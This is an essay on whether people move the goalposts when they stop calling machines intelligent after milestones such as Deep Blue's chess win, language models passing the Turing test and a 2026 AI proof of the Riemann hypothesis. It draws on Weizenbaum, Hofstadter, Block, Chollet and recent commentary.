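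Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover the missing level of explanation by working out what the learned parts of a network do. Their results so far cover only pieces of the models, whereas Weizenbaum could print a complete script at the end of his paper. The results also do not always make the models seem less intelligent. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that findings about the insides of models make it "increasingly untenable" to hold that a system trained only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) has no understanding at all. The paper grants that this view is the simplest explanation, but argues that the findings count against it because models do more than retrieve memorised fragments or continue familiar strings of words.

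Critics can accept the findings and still deny that they amount to understanding. But this dispute would make no sense if explaining a mechanism always counted against a program's intelligence. People would probably think less of a model if they learned that it did sums by looking up memorised answers, and might think more of it if they learned that it had found a general method, even if both explanations were equally plain.

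Weizenbaum's two programs would be well suited to testing this because both are small enough to explain completely. Researchers could teach one group how DOCTOR answers "Bullies" and another how its successor finds the area of a ball, then check that everyone could reproduce the steps. They could compare these groups' ratings of the programs' intelligence with those of people who had only read the conversations. If understanding the steps stops people from thinking a program intelligent, both programs should seem unintelligent once explained. Weizenbaum's own judgments in 1967 suggest that only DOCTOR would.

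## Is it moving the goalposts to stop calling a machine intelligent after a milestone?

Moving the goalposts means changing the standard for success after someone has met it. People often accuse an unnamed "they" of saying that chess needed intelligence, then denying it when a machine won. But if one person thought chess a sign of intelligence in 1979 and a different person denied it in 1997, neither has changed their standard. To support the accusation, someone has to show who said what, and when. Chess, the Turing test and research mathematics have all been milestones, meaning tasks that people named in advance, or widely treated, as signs of machine intelligence.

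### Chess

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter predicted that no chess program would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence and might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry.

In February 1996 IBM's Deep Blue won the first game of a match against Kasparov but lost the match. Hofstadter had changed his mind about chess by then, more than a year before the machine beat Kasparov in a rematch. The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times story printed just after the first match, quotes him: "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He compared the machine to something that flies without flapping its wings. In 1979 he had ranked chess with music and literature as a creative pursuit, but now he ranked it lower and said that music and writing require a soul.

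Hofstadter thus changed his standard, and he said so openly. Others had less to retract. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. He admitted that he had not expected brute calculation to contribute so much, but he still called what Deep Blue did thinking, because it could recognise and discard useless moves. The philosopher John Searle, who called Deep Blue "a hunk of junk", had long argued that mechanical thought was impossible, so he had no need to change his view.

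Some people had rejected chess as a milestone long before a machine played it well. According to Gonçalves, Turing was content to test machine intelligence with chess until 1949, when Jefferson and the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi objected that chess is unimpressive because it follows rules. They wanted mastery of language instead. Anyone who dismissed Deep Blue for the same reason was repeating an objection nearly fifty years old.

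In Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, Kasparov dates his first glimpse of artificial intelligence to the moment when Deep Blue offered him a pawn, which he calls "a wonderful and extremely human move". IBM, by contrast, played down its own machine. *Into the Deep Blue Yonder* reports the company's line that Deep Blue merely cranks out billions of possibilities, and that the real winners would be ordinary people, who would benefit from the same hardware in traffic control. A firm that sells computers has little reason to frighten its customers, so a wish to protect human uniqueness can't be the only motive for withholding the word "intelligent".

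In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written after the first match, the computer scientist Ernest Davis concedes that events had disproved Hofstadter's prediction. He argues that Hofstadter was still right in a deeper sense, because Kasparov won by stepping back from the game and working out where the machine was weak. Davis then adds that the essential point would remain even if the next program overcame this ability. This is inconsistent, because if Kasparov's win was evidence for the power of abstraction, a loss should have counted against it.

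Davis has better evidence in the same review. Deep Blue could not answer whether a bishop on a black square could ever move to a white one, or what checkmate is. A child who has played for a week can answer both. These failures show what the machine's skill lacked, regardless of who wins the match.

### The Turing test

In 1950 Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator in his test would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of picking out the machine after five minutes of questioning. He also expected that people would by then speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted" (quoted in Gonçalves).

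In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) ran the test with 284 people. Each interrogator held two typed conversations at once for five minutes, one with a person and one with a program, then decided which was the person. Jones and Bergen instructed some models to play a young person familiar with internet culture.

| Program | How often interrogators took it for the human |
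|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing a character | 73% |
| LLaMa 3.1, playing a character | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, no character | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no character | 21% |

Turing's figure means a program has to pass as the human at least 30 per cent of the time. GPT-4.5 passed 73 per cent of the time when it played a character, while ELIZA passed 23 per cent of the time. Researchers included ELIZA as a baseline to check that interrogators could recognise a weak program, and mostly they could.

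The baseline also casts doubt on the test. GPT-4o can write working software, yet it did no better than a 1966 program that looks up keywords, so the test does not measure intelligence alone. In the paper that announced the milestone, Jones and Bergen similarly concluded that the test directly measures how humanlike a system is and only indirectly how intelligent it is.

Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, went further and argued that language models are unlikely to pass at all. He thinks Turing wanted a machine with average human intelligence, mistakes included, whereas people want exceptionally good models, which he thinks should be called "artificial smartness" instead. The table partly supports his argument, since GPT-4.5 passed half as often when nobody told it to act like an ordinary person. But written instructions were enough to make it act like one, without new training,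 and Kabbach himself accepts that someone could build a model to make human mistakes.

Gonçalves, who accepts that machines now pass the Turing test, says that Turing had excluded programs engineered to pass it. In a 1951 lecture Turing warned that arranging a machine's education so that it grew into a form planned in advance would be "a gross form of cheating". This rule disqualifies ELIZA, whose poses are written into its script. It may also count against a model instructed to play a human character, although the model's command of English did not come from those instructions.

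### Research mathematics

In 2026 the milestone was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that implies that the prime numbers never stray far from their expected distribution. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), called it the challenge "most often named in advance as a warning sign". He meant a warning that AI had become dangerously capable, which leaves open whether to call it intelligent.

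In September OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An AI proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis followed in October. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the full hypothesis with the company's model Claude. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library declared "full confidence" in the proof, Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

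Some people gave AI credit at once. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, predicts that people will look back on the proof as the point when it became clear that AI had passed them at what may be the hardest mental work there is. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson mocked the doubters in the title of *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). "Stochastic parrots" is a dismissive 2021 name for language models, and Aaronson had to add a note explaining that the title was a joke. He named P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve, as the last great problem left. He says he always thought it belonged in that position, which would mean that he wasn't moving the goalposts.

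Others objected that nobody understood the proof. The Association for Human Mathematics, in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), complains of a value system that puts technical validity above "accountability, clarity, accessibility, and understanding". The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, quoted in McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026), said "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

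This is the reverse of what Weizenbaum describes. His observer thinks less of a program because he has understood it, while these mathematicians withhold approval because they have not yet understood what the machine produced. The October proof is one example of what can happen once they do. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had unpacked that proof, and a mathematician still called its implications "staggering". The praise was for the result rather than the machine's mind, but understanding the proof had not made the result seem less impressive.

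The demand for understanding is also older than the machines. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026), published in April, opens with the mathematician William Thurston's remark that mathematics produces clarity and understanding, "Not theorems, by themselves." After the Navier–Stokes announcement, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede drew on the same tradition in *After Math* (2026), which distinguishes an answer from a solution. A formal proof shows that a statement is true, but a solution must also give people ideas they can grasp and use. They point out that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for the Navier–Stokes problem, had said that a proof gives "not only certitude, but also understanding".

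In their later article, *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede write that many regard formal proof as the gold standard, and that the flood of AI formalizations might lead mathematicians to "articulate a new ideal". So the standard that many considered highest may lose its place just as machines meet it. De Toffoli and Duede can reply that formal proofs used to be intelligible too, because nobody could write a very complicated proof without grasping its main ideas. While that was true, mathematicians didn't need to say whether they valued formality or intelligibility more.

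The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was cautious for a different reason. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), he calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that it shows general intelligence, because a gifted mathematician guided the work for months. McBurnett quotes Alpöge's own account: "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

The mathematician Terence Tao had already proposed calling AI tools clever rather than intelligent. The Decoder's *Terence Tao proposes "artificial general cleverness" as a more honest label* reports his suggestion that they solve hard problems by partly improvised means, such as raw computing power or recall of training data. Tao compared the disappointment to learning how a magic trick works. He added that the awe may turn into technical respect, a possibility Weizenbaum's paragraph doesn't mention.

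### What people call essentially human

In *The AI Effect* (2023), Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested whether news of AI changes ordinary people's views of what is essential to being human. They drew up a list of twenty human attributes. People thought AI lacked ten of these, such as a sense of humour, morality and love, and shared the other ten, such as using logic, remembering things and recognising faces. Some participants read an article about advances in AI, while others read about the remarkable abilities of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each attribute was to being human.

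People who had read about AI rated the attributes that AI seemed to lack as more essential to being human. Santoro and Monin had also expected these readers to rate the attributes humans share with AI as less essential, but the readers did not. They rated logic as essential as before, even though machines were good at it.

Tesler's theorem implies the opposite, that people will demote whatever machines can do. In 1996 Hofstadter demoted chess and promoted music, but only the promotion of music matches the experiments. The comparison is loose, because a person can think love is essential to being human without considering it part of intelligence. Still, the results suggest that people respond to AI by attaching more importance to what machines still can't do, which they can do without breaking any earlier promise about what would count as success.

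### Procedures and shortcuts

People can have good or bad reasons for changing their standards of intelligence. The worst is the one Weizenbaum's observer suggests, that a program is not intelligent because it is only a collection of comprehensible procedures. If neuroscientists completely explained a human brain in steps that any patient reader could follow, the same reasoning would imply that its owner was no longer intelligent.

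Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call this kind of argument the redescription fallacy. A critic describes a system in plain, low-level terms, for example as a series of next-word predictions, and concludes that it cannot have some higher ability. By the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it is only hammers striking strings. Millière and Buckner say the critic can avoid the fallacy by showing that a system of that description is incapable of the ability in question.

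In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes an imaginary machine that looks up its side of a typed conversation. A conversation of limited length can go only a finite number of ways, and programmers have written out and stored all the sensible ones. Whenever a person types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and types its next line. Nobody could build it, since even ten words chosen from a vocabulary of a thousand can form 10³⁰ sequences. If it existed, it would pass the Turing test, but Block concludes that it would have no intelligence of its own, because the people who wrote the conversations did all the thinking. Whether behaviour is intelligent therefore depends partly on the processing that produces it.

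A critic who accepts Block's conclusion can still call a brain intelligent after its workings have been explained. Both explanations would be complete and easy to follow, but only the machine's would reveal a shortcut.

François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, looks instead at how a system acquired its skill. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn, and could have used it to learn many other things. Deep Blue got its skill from engineers. Chollet argues that the AI effect comes from confusing the process of intelligence, which the engineers carried out, with its product, the chess program. On this view, people who stopped calling chess machines intelligent after 1997 were correcting an old mistake. The argument is strongest for machines built to do one thing. It is harder to apply to a model that learns many skills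 in training, though one can still ask how much practice each skill took.

ELIZA's procedures are easy to follow, but that is not evidence against its intelligence. The case against it comes from elsewhere in the 1966 paper, where Weizenbaum says that the crucial test of understanding is whether the subject can "draw valid conclusions" from what he is told, and that carrying on a conversation is not enough. To draw such conclusions, a program must at least store selected parts of what people tell it. ELIZA discards nearly everything, keeping only a few sentences that it may bring up later.

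This argument satisfies Millière and Buckner's condition, because it names an ability and shows why this mechanism cannot supply it. It also leaves open that other programs could do better. ELIZA cannot detect the conflict when a man who called himself unmarried mentions his wife, but a present-day language model receives the whole conversation as input and can reply with a question about whether he is divorced. Anyone who denies that the model understands him will need a different argument from Weizenbaum's.

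### Telling a revision from a moved goalpost

Reaching a milestone is indirect evidence of intelligence. People chose chess because they believed that nobody could play it well without some broader ability. Revising the milestone is justified if someone can show how the machine succeeded without that ability, and can say what result would show that a machine has it. The same standard must apply to people. Revising the milestone only because a machine has reached it is moving the goalposts.

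By this test Hofstadter was right to give up chess as a measure of intelligence. He had predicted that only a general intelligence could win, and a machine that could not explain what checkmate is proved him wrong. His replacement test is much weaker. He named a challenge, music or literature of artistic quality by a computer, but said only that he would find it "a terrible thing". Requiring the composer to have a soul gives a machine nothing to achieve. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue*, the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord also moved on from chess, choosing the writing of fiction as his test because chess can in theory be reduced to mathematical operations. Mathematicians knew that decades before Deep Blue, so it can't be a lesson of the match, and it is a reason to give up chess only for someone who had never trusted it as a test.

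Denying that GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test moves the goalposts, because it means replacing the five minutes and the 70 per cent that Turing set in 1950. It is fair to decide after a pass that the test is poor evidence of intelligence, because ELIZA's tie with GPT-4o is an independent reason to doubt it. But anyone who says so should propose a better test, such as Weizenbaum's from 1966, which asks whether a machine can draw valid conclusions.

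The mathematical proofs are the hardest milestone to discount afterward. Block's machine works only if somebody has already written down the answers, and nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to store. The complaint that people cannot follow the proof raises a fair concern about the purpose of mathematics, one that mathematicians raised long before 2026. But it is not a good reason to deny that the machine is intelligent, since a proof can be hard to follow however it was found. Marcus's objection is better because it concerns something specific, the months of human guidance, and would no longer apply if a model proved an equally difficult theorem after a one-line request.
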